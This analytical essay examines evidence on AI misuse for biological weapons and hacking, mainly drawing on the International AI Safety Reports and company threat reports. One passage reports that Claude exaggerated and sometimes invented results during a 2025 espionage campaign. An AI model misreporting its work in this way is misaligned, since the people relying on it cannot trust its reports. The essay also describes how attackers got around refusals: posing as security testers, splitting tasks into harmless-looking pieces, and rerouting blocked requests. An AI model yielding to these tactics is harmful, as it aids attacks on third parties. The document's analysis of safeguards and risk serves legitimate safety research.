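One side stresses the need for materials and tacit skill, meaning know-how that is hard to put into words, such as seeing at a glance whether cells are healthy. The 2025 report notes that even government weapons programmes have failed at producing, stabilising and spreading biological agents. Hong and colleagues' trial gives this view some support. Only nine of the 153 participants completed the core tasks, even though the organisers provided a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, and simplified some of the tasks. A real attacker would also have to find a laboratory and materials, and combine the separate tasks into one project.

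Others think these barriers are getting lower. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) points to cheaper DNA synthesis, standard kits and easily available equipment. It also describes a 2024 laboratory trial in which Claude gave the eight participants no measurable uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well. The trial was too small, and its tasks too basic, to settle much. In Hong and colleagues' much larger trial, though, more than half of the people without AI grew cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult. Tacit skill may be a smaller obstacle in some parts of the work than in others.

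The rate of progress is the better argument on this side. In Anthropic's planning trials, the uplift was 1.53 times for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4, the next model up. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, because models and users' skill with them will both improve. Their participants used models that are now more than a year old.

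Some simple arithmetic shows why both sides can look at the same results and disagree. Suppose a project has three steps, a novice has a 50% chance at each, and AI raises this to 60%. The chance of completing all three goes from 12.5% to 21.6%, so small gains on each step add up to an uplift of 1.7 times. Now suppose that AI helps with only two of the steps and that one novice in 1,000 manages the third. The chance of success then goes from

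0.5 × 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.025% to 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.001 = 0.036%.

The uplift is still 1.44 times, but that means only 11 more successes per 100,000 attempts. People who stress materials and skill think the third step will stay hard. Those who stress rapid progress think AI or cheaper equipment will soon make it easier, and that even a few extra successes are too many when the result could be a pandemic.

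There is also a debate over whether novices or experts gain more from AI. Novices are far more numerous but need help with everything, while an expert may need help with only one step and may already have a laboratory. OpenAI's GPT-4 study suggested that experts may gain more. In Anthropic's 2026 trial of Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with PhDs who used the model scored an average of 0.64 out of 1 for their plans, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. Graders considered none of the plans fully workable. Hands-on trials have mostly tested novices.

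General-purpose models may also make specialised biology software easier to use. Programs that design proteins, for example, used to require a trained user, but an AI agent can now run some of them on request. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry group, lists this as one of two main categories of risk. Many of these tools have no safeguards to circumvent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of 375 of them in which only 3% had any.

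There is also no agreement on how much uplift would be too much. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (August 2026) still lists uplift studies and practical thresholds for unacceptable risk among the topics that need research. Anthropic's limit of 2.8 times is its own estimate, and the company accepts that a planning trial on paper is a weak guide to what would happen in reality.

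There is much less evidence on chemical weapons. Anthropic ran no tests of its own on chemical risks for Claude Opus 4 and relied on analysis by the British and American government institutes. Gray Swan's benchmark measures how often attackers get past safeguards on chemical questions, but far less is public about how much the answers would help them.

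## Cyber capability and recorded misuse

Researchers can test an AI model's hacking skills far more directly than its usefulness for making weapons. They can build a practice network with known weaknesses, tell the model to break in, and watch what it does. Criminals and spies attack real computers every day, so researchers can study cases of actual misuse too.

### Test results in late 2024

The International AI Safety Report 2025 describes rapid improvement in AI cyber capability from a low base (section 2.1.3). One test used software from the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition organised by the US defence research agency DARPA. OpenAI's o1 found 79% of the vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could use), while GPT-4o, released four months earlier, found 21%. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles from professional competitions, scores rose from 10% (four puzzles) for Claude 3 Opus to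 17.5% (seven puzzles) for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Finding a flaw in code that a model can read is easier than breaking into a system, because a break-in takes many steps and one wrong character can ruin it. Without hints, models solved none of the puzzles that had taken the best human teams more than 11 minutes. OpenAI rated o1 low-risk for cyberattacks, and no published AI system had broken into a real network on its own.

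The International AI Safety Report 2025 explains why scores on cyber tests may overstate or understate a model's ability. As with other public tests, a model may score too high because the puzzles were in its training data. But tests usually count a near miss as a failure, even when a person with moderate experience could fix the mistake and complete the attack.

Philip Fox, who worked on both editions, writes in *5 Takes on Mythos* that the 2025 edition discussed cyber risk in largely hypothetical terms. This is fair for serious attacks, but the edition did record that state-sponsored hackers had asked AI models to translate technical papers, explain published vulnerabilities and fix errors in scripts. Ordinary programmers make the same requests, so the hackers probably needed no jailbreak for most of them.

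### When attackers would gain

Attackers and defenders can both use AI to look for flaws, so better AI doesn't automatically favour either. The International AI Safety Report 2025 expects it to favour attackers only if AI automates attacks but not the matching defensive work, or if attackers get the best AI while some defenders lack it.

Defence includes installing software fixes, which AI may not speed up much. Suppose a hospital needs 30 days to test a fix and install it on every machine, and attackers need 20 days to work out how to exploit the flaw. The hospital is exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, that rises to 29 days, even if the hospital has the same AI. The 2025 report gives the real example of Heartbleed, a flaw that continued to expose systems for weeks after a fix was available.

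Defenders have unequal access to AI security tools. Small companies may be unable to afford them, and power grid operators are slow to adopt new technology because they must follow safety rules that criminals don't.

The same section describes both conditions as partly present already, saying that much of the code in use had never been thoroughly checked by AI and that hospitals may adopt AI defences slowly. The 2025 report is therefore less reassuring on this point than the word "only" suggests, although it concludes that the overall effect on the balance was unclear.

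### Why safeguards are harder to draw

A filter for biological weapons can block a fairly narrow set of subjects that few people need to discuss, but computer security has no such set. Someone who asks an AI model to check whether a server has a certain flaw may run the server or may be planning to steal from it, and the correct answer is the same either way. Blocking the request stops the thief but also leaves the owner without help.

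In the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues warn that overly aggressive safeguards can hamper defenders. Attackers may be able to switch to an open-weight model with no filters, while a hospital's security team may have to use whichever model the hospital has approved.

Companies have responded by checking who is asking. According to *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), Anthropic's most capable models block plainly criminal work, such as developing ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays). The company handles riskier requests that could help either attackers or defenders through a verification programme for professional defenders. This is a sensible way to distinguish between people who make the same request, but it works only if the verified person is the one using the account.

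### Mythos and the jump in 2026

The 2024 test scores are now mainly of historical interest. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had a similar model. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls this arrangement, Project Glasswing, a differential access programme. It gave some defenders the best AI first, in an attempt to reverse the unequal access that the 2025 report had warned about.

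Anthropic had a commercial interest in describing Claude Mythos Preview as uniquely powerful, so outside evidence matters. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the UK AI Security Institute found that the model was a step up from earlier ones and significantly better at simulated multi-stage attacks. But Quinn reported for the technology news site DIGIT that the institute couldn't determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

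Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June. It combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Mythos Preview solved nearly everything on Cybench, where 17.5% had been a notable score two years before.

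Some sceptics had concluded that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were about equal. Epoch AI traces part of this disagreement to some testers having used an earlier version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Several older benchmarks were also too easy to show a difference between the two models.

It is less clear how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws. Recorded serious vulnerabilities at 21 notable organisations were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so more searching could have raised the numbers even if the model was no better at finding flaws.

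Mythos Preview found only one minor vulnerability in curl, heavily checked software for transferring data. The other four flaws it reported were false alarms. Epoch AI takes this as evidence that earlier AI tools were already good at finding flaws. It could also mean that curl had few flaws left. Elsewhere, the model's skill at writing exploits helped defenders, because a working exploit shows that a suspected flaw is real.

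The biggest measured improvement is therefore in exploit writing, which attackers need, while defenders still have to install patches themselves. This is close to the first kind of imbalance in the 2025 report, at least for anyone slow to update software.

### One model with and without safeguards

Anthropic released a public version on 9 June 2026. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for such a model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, and Claude Mythos 5 was for approved partners. The two share a base model, but Mythos 5 drops the restrictions in areas such as cybersecurity, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*.

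When someone asks Fable 5 for risky help with cybersecurity or biology, the system can pass the request to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. On one test of complete attacks in Epoch AI's review, Mythos 5 succeeded in 36.7% of runs and Opus 4.8 in 16.6%. When this safeguard works, the user therefore gets a model with about half of Mythos 5's success rate on that test, although Opus 4.8 may also refuse the request.

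Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* states that Fable 5 provides no unique offensive capabilities. This is true only while the safeguards work, because the underlying model has those capabilities. Anyone who got past the safeguards completely would have something close to Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. The 2025 report's question about how easily people can circumvent safeguards therefore applies directly to Fable 5.

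The early evidence was encouraging. SecurityWeek reported that outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for flaws in the safeguards and found no universal jailbreak. If such jailbreaks turned up at random, once every 333 hours on average, the chance of finding none in 1,000 hours would be

*e*^(−3) ≈ 5%.

So the true average for testers at that skill level was probably longer than 333 hours. A group of full-time attackers could still put in several times as many hours. They also might not need a universal jailbreak, since a hacker can get useful help with one step of an attack and do the rest by hand.

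The safeguards also interfere with ordinary work. Anthropic said that fewer than 5% of sessions triggered the switch to Opus 4.8. Its newest filter for weapons questions refuses 0.05% of traffic, so the switch could be up to 100 times as common, although the two figures don't measure quite the same thing and switching models is less disruptive than a refusal. Anthropic temporarily suspended access to both models after the launch. Fable 5 then returned with a new filter that flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding.

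Anthropic kept the split in its next versions. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 became generally available while Mythos 5.1 remained limited to vetted partners. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* argues that this widens the gap between defenders who can get approval and pay for Mythos and those who can't. A small hospital can subscribe to Fable, but some of its security questions will go to the weaker model. Restricting access to Mythos keeps the best tool from criminals, but also from many of the defenders the 2025 report raised concerns about.

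### The espionage campaign of 2025

The 2025 report left open how widely people used jailbreaks to cause harm outside research. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case since then. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful.

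They used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, inside a larger program of their own. A person chose a target, and the program split the attack into small jobs for several copies of Claude. One copy might look for weak points in a network while another tested stolen passwords. People reviewed the results at important moments. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person worked for two to ten minutes.

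The hackers bypassed Claude's trained refusals by claiming to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences, and by splitting the plan into tasks that each looked legitimate on its own. Monitoring eventually detected the sustained activity, and Anthropic closed the accounts as it found them over the next ten days, but the group had already stolen data by then.

Claude mainly gave the hackers extra labour and speed. It could run many operations at once but gave them few new methods, since they relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source tools. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, based on patterns such as the number and pace of requests. This figure excludes strategic decisions such as choosing targets, which people made. Claude also exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting passwords that didn't work, so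 the hackers had to check its claims.

The case shows that a jailbreak can contribute to serious harm outside a laboratory. But nearly all the public detail comes from one company, which named none of the victims. In the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues describe the campaign as semi-autonomous and add that nobody had reported an attack that was autonomous from start to finish.

### Cases from 2026

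Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) is the largest collection of recent cases and covers activity from December 2025 to August 2026. The table lists ten of these cases, in all of which the users had versions of Claude less powerful than Fable or Mythos.

| Who used Claude | What happened to the safeguards | What the AI added |
|---|---|---|
| Russian spies targeting more than 20 organisations | Failed to stop it; Anthropic describes no particular trick | Rebuilt malicious software whenever security products detected it |
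| Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group | Some attacks ran on victims' stolen AI accounts | Speed, including theft from about 200 customers of one software company |
| Chinese-speaking hackers, two of them undergraduates | Failed to stop it; Anthropic describes no particular trick | A round-the-clock search for unknown software flaws |
| One French-speaking activist attacking political groups | Bypassed account controls with stolen keys | Enough labour for one person to get into at least 14 organisations |
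| Weapons engineers in Yemen | Blocked many requests; users hid their purpose and split up the work | Guidance software for rockets and missiles |
| A Russian buyer evading trade controls | Bypassed location limits; each request looked ordinary | Supplier searches, letters and tender documents |
| A Russian propagandist in the Central African Republic | Claude refused to name people as militants; the user tried another angle | Radio scripts, staff contracts and online posts |
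| Virologists using an unauthorised reseller | Blocked, after which the reseller sent such requests to another company's model | Later, editing help with research papers |
| A bird flu researcher | Filters on stronger models pushed the user to weak ones | Mostly clerical help, and some help planning studies |
| Two researchers working on toxins | Filters mostly didn't apply, by design | Help with designing and analysing molecules |

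Several of these people used someone else's account, so they didn't need a clever prompt. Companies that build products on Claude identify themselves with an API key, a long password that lets their software send requests billed to the company. Thieves who find a key can run attacks under the owner's name and at the owner's expense. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks, and the French-speaking activist worked entirely on stolen keys for a month. Better refusal training might have stopped some of their requests, but checks on who opened an account would have examined the keys' owners rather than the thieves.

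Limits on access to the strongest models held up better. A Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, with the stated goal of accessing a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't released. The attacker stole keys from one vendor but never gained access to the model.

In the virology case, a reseller was giving researchers access to Claude in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. When Claude's filters blocked some of their requests, the reseller changed its software to send such requests to more permissive models, and Claude wrote much of the code for this. Claude's safeguards worked as intended, but they couldn't keep the researchers from getting help elsewhere.

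The filters arguably did more good in the case of the bird flu researcher, who exchanged thousands of messages with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic estimates that these models helped much less than a stronger one would have. It isn't certain that any of the biological cases were misuse. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists meant harm, and similar research can lead to vaccines. When the company searched 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

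A serious attempt also doesn't always cause serious harm. The engineers in Yemen test-fired a guided rocket, which apparently failed, and went back to Claude within hours to find out why. A French advertising company used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles, most of which got little visible response from readers. Counting such attempts as successful attacks would exaggerate the damage.

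Anthropic concludes that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers, and CyberScoop repeated the point. The cases make this plausible, especially that of the activist who did the work of a team. But case reports, unlike uplift studies, have no comparison group, so they don't show what the same people would have achieved without AI. The undergraduates were studying computing, and one had worked for a security company. The weapons engineers already had expertise and hardware.

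### Evidence from outside Anthropic

Other companies have published cases too. Bengio and colleagues cite Google's discovery of malware that contacts an AI service while it runs and uses the answers to change its own behaviour. The AI company can disable such malware by closing the account it uses. They also cite a ransomware group that deployed a data-destroying script, probably written by a language model. They judge that AI's contribution to data and password theft in general appears limited and secondary to other causes, although some attackers probably wouldn't have acted without it.

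Independent investigators have confirmed parts of Anthropic's account. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that tracks the Russian mercenary group, gave Anthropic the tip that led to the propagandist in the Central African Republic. It had found that the Wagner Group created and funded the radio station involved. Microsoft separately described how the Russian spies infected hotel guests' devices. These sources are evidence that the operations took place, but Anthropic remains the main source for what Claude contributed.

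News reports add little on that question. The Associated Press story that WDBO carried and CyberScoop's report both attribute the September findings to Anthropic, so neither is independent evidence.

### Why the cases give no rate

Threat reports don't show how widely people use jailbreaks for harm, because they give neither the number of people who do it nor the total number of users. Anthropic says that its published cases, which it chose because they were notable or new, aren't typical misuse. A company may also leave out a case to protect an investigation or avoid embarrassment, and it has some reason to publish cases that make its security team look good or support its policies. Anthropic, for example, concludes that the most advanced biological help should be available only to approved users, which is also how it sells that help.

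Companies don't detect all misuse, so the record underrepresents the people who are best at hiding it. Each company can see only the activity on its own service, which is often just part of an operation. No AI company can see what someone does with an open-weight model on a private computer.

Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The share they scored as medium-risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. They took this as a sign that more people were using AI for dangerous work inside other people's networks, but acknowledged that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

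Better detection could in principle explain all of it. Suppose that 300 high-risk and 600 low-risk attackers use a service in each half of the year. In the first half, the company catches half of each group, or 150 and 300, so high-risk attackers make up 33% of those it catches. In the second half, new detectors catch 75% of the high-risk group but only 30% of the low-risk one, or 225 and 180. The high-risk share is now

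225 ÷ 405 ≈ 56%,

although the attackers haven't changed at all. The real increase may well be genuine, since the accounts also showed more activity that takes place after a break-in. But Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough detail to classify, so their figures can't show how common such attackers are among Claude's users.

About 67% of the banned users developed malicious software with AI, while only 6.5% used it to move from one computer to another inside a network. The espionage campaign of 2025 was therefore unusual even among the cases that Anthropic caught and could describe well.

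The same problem arises in measuring AI's overall effect on cyberattacks. Companies recorded more attacks of several kinds in 2024 and 2025, but Bengio and colleagues point out that some of the increase could come from better detection. Attackers may also have become more active for reasons other than AI.

Counting jailbreaks would be harder still. The hackers in the espionage campaign clearly used one when they posed as security testers. But the Russian buyer's requests each looked ordinary, and the toxin researchers asked for things that the filters allowed. A count of jailbreaks would miss the last two cases, and counting every banned account instead would include people who never had to get past a refusal.

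A company could have people check a random sample of its conversations and publish how many were malicious, which would give a better estimate of the rate of misuse. The sample would have to be very large. If one conversation in a million involved a jailbreak for a serious crime, a random sample of 100,000 would have about a 90% chance of containing none. A service with 10 million conversations a day would still have about ten such conversations daily.

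## How the report combined the evidence into a hedged conclusion

Any argument that weak safeguards lead to serious harm depends on how many people try to misuse AI models, which nobody knows. The International AI Safety Report 2025 never sets out this argument in one place. It discusses jailbreaks in the chapters on risk management and weapons in the chapters on risks, so readers have to connect the two themselves.

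### The argument, premise by premise

The full argument that the risk of misuse is serious has four premises: people can get past the safeguards, without them the model gives real help with something harmful, someone will try to use it for that, and the remaining obstacles (such as finding a laboratory) won't stop everyone who tries.

The table shows how far the 2025 report supports each premise. The ratings in the last column are an interpretation of the report's wording, because the report has no scale of confidence. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has one, and uses "likely" only for a probability of at least 66%.

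| Premise | Position in the 2025 report | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| People can get past the safeguards | Users have consistently done so | High |
| The model gives real help | Yes for experts planning a biological attack and for simpler hacking tasks; uncertain for novices | Medium |
| Someone will try | State-sponsored hackers already use AI; evidence about people who want biological weapons is mostly secret | High for hacking, unstated for weapons |
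| Other obstacles won't stop them | Weapons still take substantial expertise and resources; some defenders are slow to fix flaws | Low for weapons, medium for hacking |
| So the risk is serious | Real-world effect "remains unclear" for weapons; effect on the balance between attackers and defenders also unclear | Left open |

The premise about getting past safeguards has the best support, but strong evidence for one premise can't make up for weak evidence for another. Suppose a reader thinks the four premises have a 95%, 70%, 80% and 40% chance of being true, each assuming that the ones before it are. The chance that all four are true is

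0.95 × 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.40 ≈ 21%.

Raising the 95% to 100% would only increase the total from 21% to about 22%. The remaining 79% includes cases where a premise is partly true and some risk remains. For instance, the other obstacles might stop 99 of 100 would-be attackers, but the hundredth could still do a lot of damage.

The International AI Safety Report 2025 does not combine the evidence into an estimate because, it says, nobody has a fully validated way to assess how likely or severe the harms from general-purpose AI are. Turning a test score into a reliable risk figure requires strong assumptions about how people will use the model. The report also lists assessing the overall risk of weapons development, rather than the risk of each tool separately, as an unsolved problem. By comparison, some nuclear regulators require operators to estimate the probability of particular accidents and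 keep it below a set limit.

### Risk as a product of four numbers

A rough formula can still be useful. In the Interim Report, Bengio and the writers accepted that risk calculations too uncertain to rely on might at least clarify people's assumptions. For misuse, the 2025 glossary's combination of probability and severity could be written as

risk = attempts × chance of bypass × added chance of success × harm.

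"Attempts" is the number of people who try to use the model for an attack in a year. The chance of bypass is the share of them who get past the safeguards. The added chance of success is how much the model raises their chance of carrying out the attack, given every other obstacle they face. It therefore refers to uplift in the real world rather than on a written test. Harm is the average damage from a successful attack. The result is the yearly damage the model adds to what would have happened anyway.

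The figures in the next table are invented. They are based on 1,000 attempts a year and $10 million of damage per successful attack. The weak safeguard fails 50% of the time, and the strong one 5%.

| Added chance of success | Yearly harm, weak safeguard | Yearly harm, strong safeguard | Value of the better safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 0.1 percentage points | $5 million | $0.5 million | $4.5 million |
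| 2 percentage points | $100 million | $10 million | $90 million |

If the model gives no real help, the weak safeguard costs nothing, and a company that spent millions improving it would be wasting its money. If the model adds two percentage points to the chance of harm, the same weakness costs $90 million a year. A finding that people can easily jailbreak a model is therefore weak evidence of danger until someone also measures what the model can do for them.

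The formula also shows why a serious estimate would have been so vague. Suppose that researchers know each of the four numbers only to within a range whose top is ten times its bottom. If all four were at the top of their ranges, the risk would be 10⁴, or 10,000, times as high as if all four were at the bottom. Independent errors partly cancel out, so a more realistic range for the total would span a factor of about

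10^√4 = 100.

A government that learned only that the yearly harm was between $1 million and $100 million might reasonably ask for more research.

Multiplying averages can also give the wrong answer, because the people who are best at getting past safeguards may need the least help. Imagine 900 beginners who each have a 10% chance of bypassing the safeguards and would gain two percentage points, and 100 experts who have a 90% chance but would gain only 0.1 points. The expected number of extra successful attacks is

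900 × 0.10 × 0.02 + 100 × 0.90 × 0.001 = 1.89.

Using the average chance of bypass (18%) and the average gain (1.81 points) would give 1,000 × 0.18 × 0.0181 ≈ 3.26, which is about 70% too high. The International AI Safety Report 2025 makes the related point that managing misuse depends on how skilled attackers are in practice.

### Four reasons for saying "unclear"

The writers use "unclear" and "uncertain" for several different situations, which call for different responses.

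Some of the uncertainty came from a lack of data. Nobody had counted how often jailbreaks led to harm or published a trial of novices doing laboratory work with an AI model's help. Research can resolve this kind of uncertainty, and Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial later provided some of the missing evidence.

In other cases the data existed but was secret. The International AI Safety Report 2025 explains that key evidence about malicious actors, and about the technical problems that hold them back, is confidential so that it can't help anyone build a weapon. "Unclear" here describes what the public knows. A minister with access to intelligence reports may be able to get a much better answer, and the report notes that policymakers have to combine the published evidence with classified research. AI companies also keep information from governments, for both commercial and safety reasons.

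Experts also disagreed about the same evidence. Some thought that risks such as AI-enabled biological attacks were decades away, while others thought that general-purpose AI could harm whole societies within a few years. The Interim Report by Bengio et al. says that such differences often come from different expectations about how fast AI will improve, what society will do to limit the risks, and how well that will work, which are questions another laboratory trial wouldn't settle.

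The Interim Report's page of "Differing views" records little of this disagreement. It includes objections from only one panel member, Ciarán Seoighe of Ireland, and none of them concerns safeguards. Seoighe found the tone "excessively negative" and worried that policymakers might conclude the outlook was bleak whatever they did. Seoighe also wanted more on education, democracy and the information people rely on, and called the lack of human rights assessments a significant omission.

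The 2025 edition seems to take up some of this. It briefly discusses human rights impact assessments, and its key findings include a warning against fatalism. The nearly empty page from 2024 doesn't show that everyone agreed about misuse, because only panel members could have their views noted there. A disagreement between two of the writers would not have appeared.

The last reason is that the models kept changing. Bengio's note about o3 is the clearest example. OpenAI's early results showed o3 beating many human experts on some of the hardest tests of programming and scientific reasoning. It also did far better on a test of abstract reasoning than many experts, including Bengio, had thought possible until recently. Bengio writes that better scores in science and programming had previously come with more evidence of cyber and biological risks, and that the trends could have "profound implications".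 But he adds that o3 might also help people defend themselves, and that there was no information "to confirm nor rule out major novel and/or immediate risks".

In terms of the formula, Bengio warned in the note that the added chance of success might have risen while the evidence on bypassing safeguards stayed the same. He asked readers to keep this in mind but didn't revise any of the conclusions, and readers couldn't tell how much to adjust them. The warning was reasonable, since o3 later outscored most of the experts who took a test of practical virology. But it was about test scores, which have turned out to be a poor guide to what novices can do in a laboratory.

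### The evidence dilemma

Governments face an evidence dilemma because they have to make decisions before these uncertainties are resolved. If a government acts early, its measures may be ineffective or unnecessary. If it waits for strong evidence, a sudden jump in what AI can do may leave society unprepared, or make it too late to reduce the risk.

The International AI Safety Report 2025 gives the example of students cheating with AI, which went from negligible to widespread within a year. A school that waited for a good study of the problem would have done nothing while the cheating spread. Schools could still change their exams afterwards, but nobody can take back an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

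Being unsure about a risk doesn't make waiting the neutral choice. Suppose that a precaution costs $20 million and would prevent $500 million of damage if the danger is real. On average, the precaution pays for itself if the chance that the danger is real is higher than

$20 million ÷ $500 million = 4%.

A government that could only put the chance between 1% and 50% could not be certain that it should act, but acting would be justified across most of that range. If the damage were $5 billion, the threshold for acting would fall to 0.4%. However, the calculation assumes that the precaution works, and a measure that blocks useful research may cost much more than its budget once the lost research is counted.

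The International AI Safety Report 2025 describes two kinds of policy that may ease the dilemma. Under one, a company or government decides in advance which test results will trigger which precautions, so nobody has to argue from scratch when the results arrive. Under the other, the developer must provide evidence that a model is safe before releasing it. Uncertainty then favours delay, whereas it favours release when critics have to prove danger. The report doesn't choose between these policies, and both need better tests than anyone had at the time.

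### Marginal risk and the boiling frog

Bengio and the other writers say that judging models by marginal risk helps keep restrictions in proportion to the danger. There is little point in restricting a chatbot for giving information that anyone can find with a search engine.

The comparison doesn't always favour release, so a general verdict on open models would be wrong about some harms. Chatbots from 2023 gave people little more help with biological weapons than the internet did. But several studies found that open image generators had led to a significant increase in sexual images of children and of adults who hadn't consented.

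The main objection is the "boiling frog" problem, named after the story of a frog that stays in slowly heating water because it never notices a sudden change. Suppose that a regulator allows any model that adds less than 15% to the existing risk, and each new model adds 10%. Every model passes. After ten releases, the risk is

1.10¹⁰ ≈ 2.6

times the original level, and after 20 it is about 6.7 times. Nobody ever approved a sevenfold increase, but it happened because each model became part of the baseline for the next. Companies that compare their models with those of their rivals can produce the same result together, even if each of them applies the test honestly.

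The writers propose setting a limit on total risk first and then judging each model's marginal risk against it. A model that adds only 10% would fail if that took the total over the limit. Stronger defences elsewhere in society could also keep the total from rising. This is a good approach in principle, but it requires an estimate of total risk, which the writers say nobody can yet make reliably. A government could instead compare every new model with a fixed baseline, such as what people could do with the internet alone. This is cruder, but it would at least make a long series of small increases visible.

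### Objections from both sides

Critics of the 2025 report's reasoning can argue that a jailbreak shows a flaw but not a danger. If a researcher gets a chatbot to explain how to make a bomb, its training has failed, but the explanation may be wrong or available in a library. The formula supports this objection, and the 2025 report partly supports it too, since it does not infer real-world harm from the ease of jailbreaking. The report's summary distinguishes flaws from dangers less carefully, describing outputs as "overtly unsafe" without saying whether they would help anyone.

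A weak safeguard can matter before the model is dangerous. Developers had tried and failed for years to stop jailbreaks, while o1 scored more than five times as high on one set of questions about biological attacks as a model released months earlier. A company that starts working on its safeguards only after its model becomes dangerous will probably be late. This is a good reason to measure and fix weak safeguards early, but it doesn't justify describing every jailbreak as a near-disaster.

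Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University raised a deeper objection in their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*. They argued that whether an answer is harmful usually depends on facts the model can't see. An email asking someone to open an attachment, for example, is harmless unless the attachment contains malicious software. Because training can't teach a model to refuse only criminals, they think the main defences against misuse should be outside the model, such as in the email system that scans the attachment.

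Kapoor was a writer of the 2025 report and Narayanan was a senior adviser, and some of the report is compatible with their view. Bengio and the others say that training can't account for the context in which someone will use an answer. They also count controls on laboratory equipment and materials as part of defence in depth.

Controls outside the model also reduce the added chance of success for everyone, whichever model they use. A safeguard on ChatGPT doesn't stop someone who uses an open-weight model with its refusals removed, but a DNA supplier that checks its orders can stop both kinds of user. These checks need maintenance too. The report cites a study in which some screening software missed a large proportion of dangerous sequences that AI tools had redesigned. After an update, the software detected about 97% of them.

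The objection is strongest for requests that many honest people make, such as help with an email or a piece of code. It is weaker for detailed questions about weapons. Very few people have a good reason to ask a public chatbot those questions, so a company can block most of them without knowing who is asking. Safeguards inside and outside the model also reduce different numbers in the formula, so a company need not choose between them.

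People who are more worried about AI can object that the hedges make the risk sound smaller than it is. A busy reader may take "unclear" to mean "probably low", and that mistake could have permanent consequences. The writers warn that if someone discovers a dangerous ability in a tool that is already public, there may be little anyone can do. The Interim Report invoked the precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty is no excuse for ignoring a serious threat. The 2025 Executive Summary uses the more balanced "evidence dilemma" instead.

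A more alarming conclusion would have gone beyond the evidence. The precautionary principle also doesn't specify how much precaution is enough, and almost any new technology could conceivably lead to a disaster. Still, the biology chapter warns that rapid progress was making it "increasingly hard to rule out large-scale risks" from models in the near future, a fairly strong statement for such a cautious document.

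The hedges were justified, but they would have been more useful if the report had identified its weakest premise or given a range of probabilities with reasons. Readers would then have known what kind of new evidence should change their minds. Seoighe could find the Interim Report too pessimistic, and others might find its successor too optimistic, but neither report gave a number for them to dispute.

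### How the 2026 edition changed the balance

The 2026 edition revises several of the premises, though not all in the same direction. Bengio and colleagues write that it has become harder to get harmful answers out of AI systems, although users can still sometimes get them by rewording a request or splitting it into smaller steps. This is milder than the 2025 report's claim that users consistently got past safeguards with relative ease.

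The 2026 report expresses more concern than the 2025 edition about what the models can do. It says that controlled studies and new tests suggest AI can give substantially more help with weapons development than the internet alone, but that larger studies need to confirm this. The main study behind this was Anthropic's trial with Claude Opus 4. The report calls it a "real-world uplift study", which overstates what was a small trial in which people only wrote plans.

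The evidence that people will try to misuse AI also became stronger for hacking. The 2025 report said that state-sponsored groups were exploring AI, and the 2026 report said that criminals and state-linked attackers were actively using it. For biological weapons, the 2025 report said that substantial expertise and resources were still necessary. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues instead say it is difficult to assess how much material obstacles still hold people back. This assessment is less reassuring than the earlier one, but it does not claim that the obstacles have gone.

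Together, these changes could raise or lower the risk. If better safeguards cut the chance of bypass to a tenth of what it was, but better models made the added chance of success 20 times as high, the risk would double. If better models made it only 5 times as high, the risk would halve. The 2026 report gives no figures to show which case is closer to the truth. It describes the main gap in the evidence on biological and chemical weapons as how to turn measured abilities into estimates of risk.

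Bengio and colleagues still describe the evidence dilemma, but their warning about acting early has changed slightly. In 2025, the worry was that early measures might be ineffective or unnecessary. They now add that such measures might be harmful, or that governments might be unable to remove them once they are in place.

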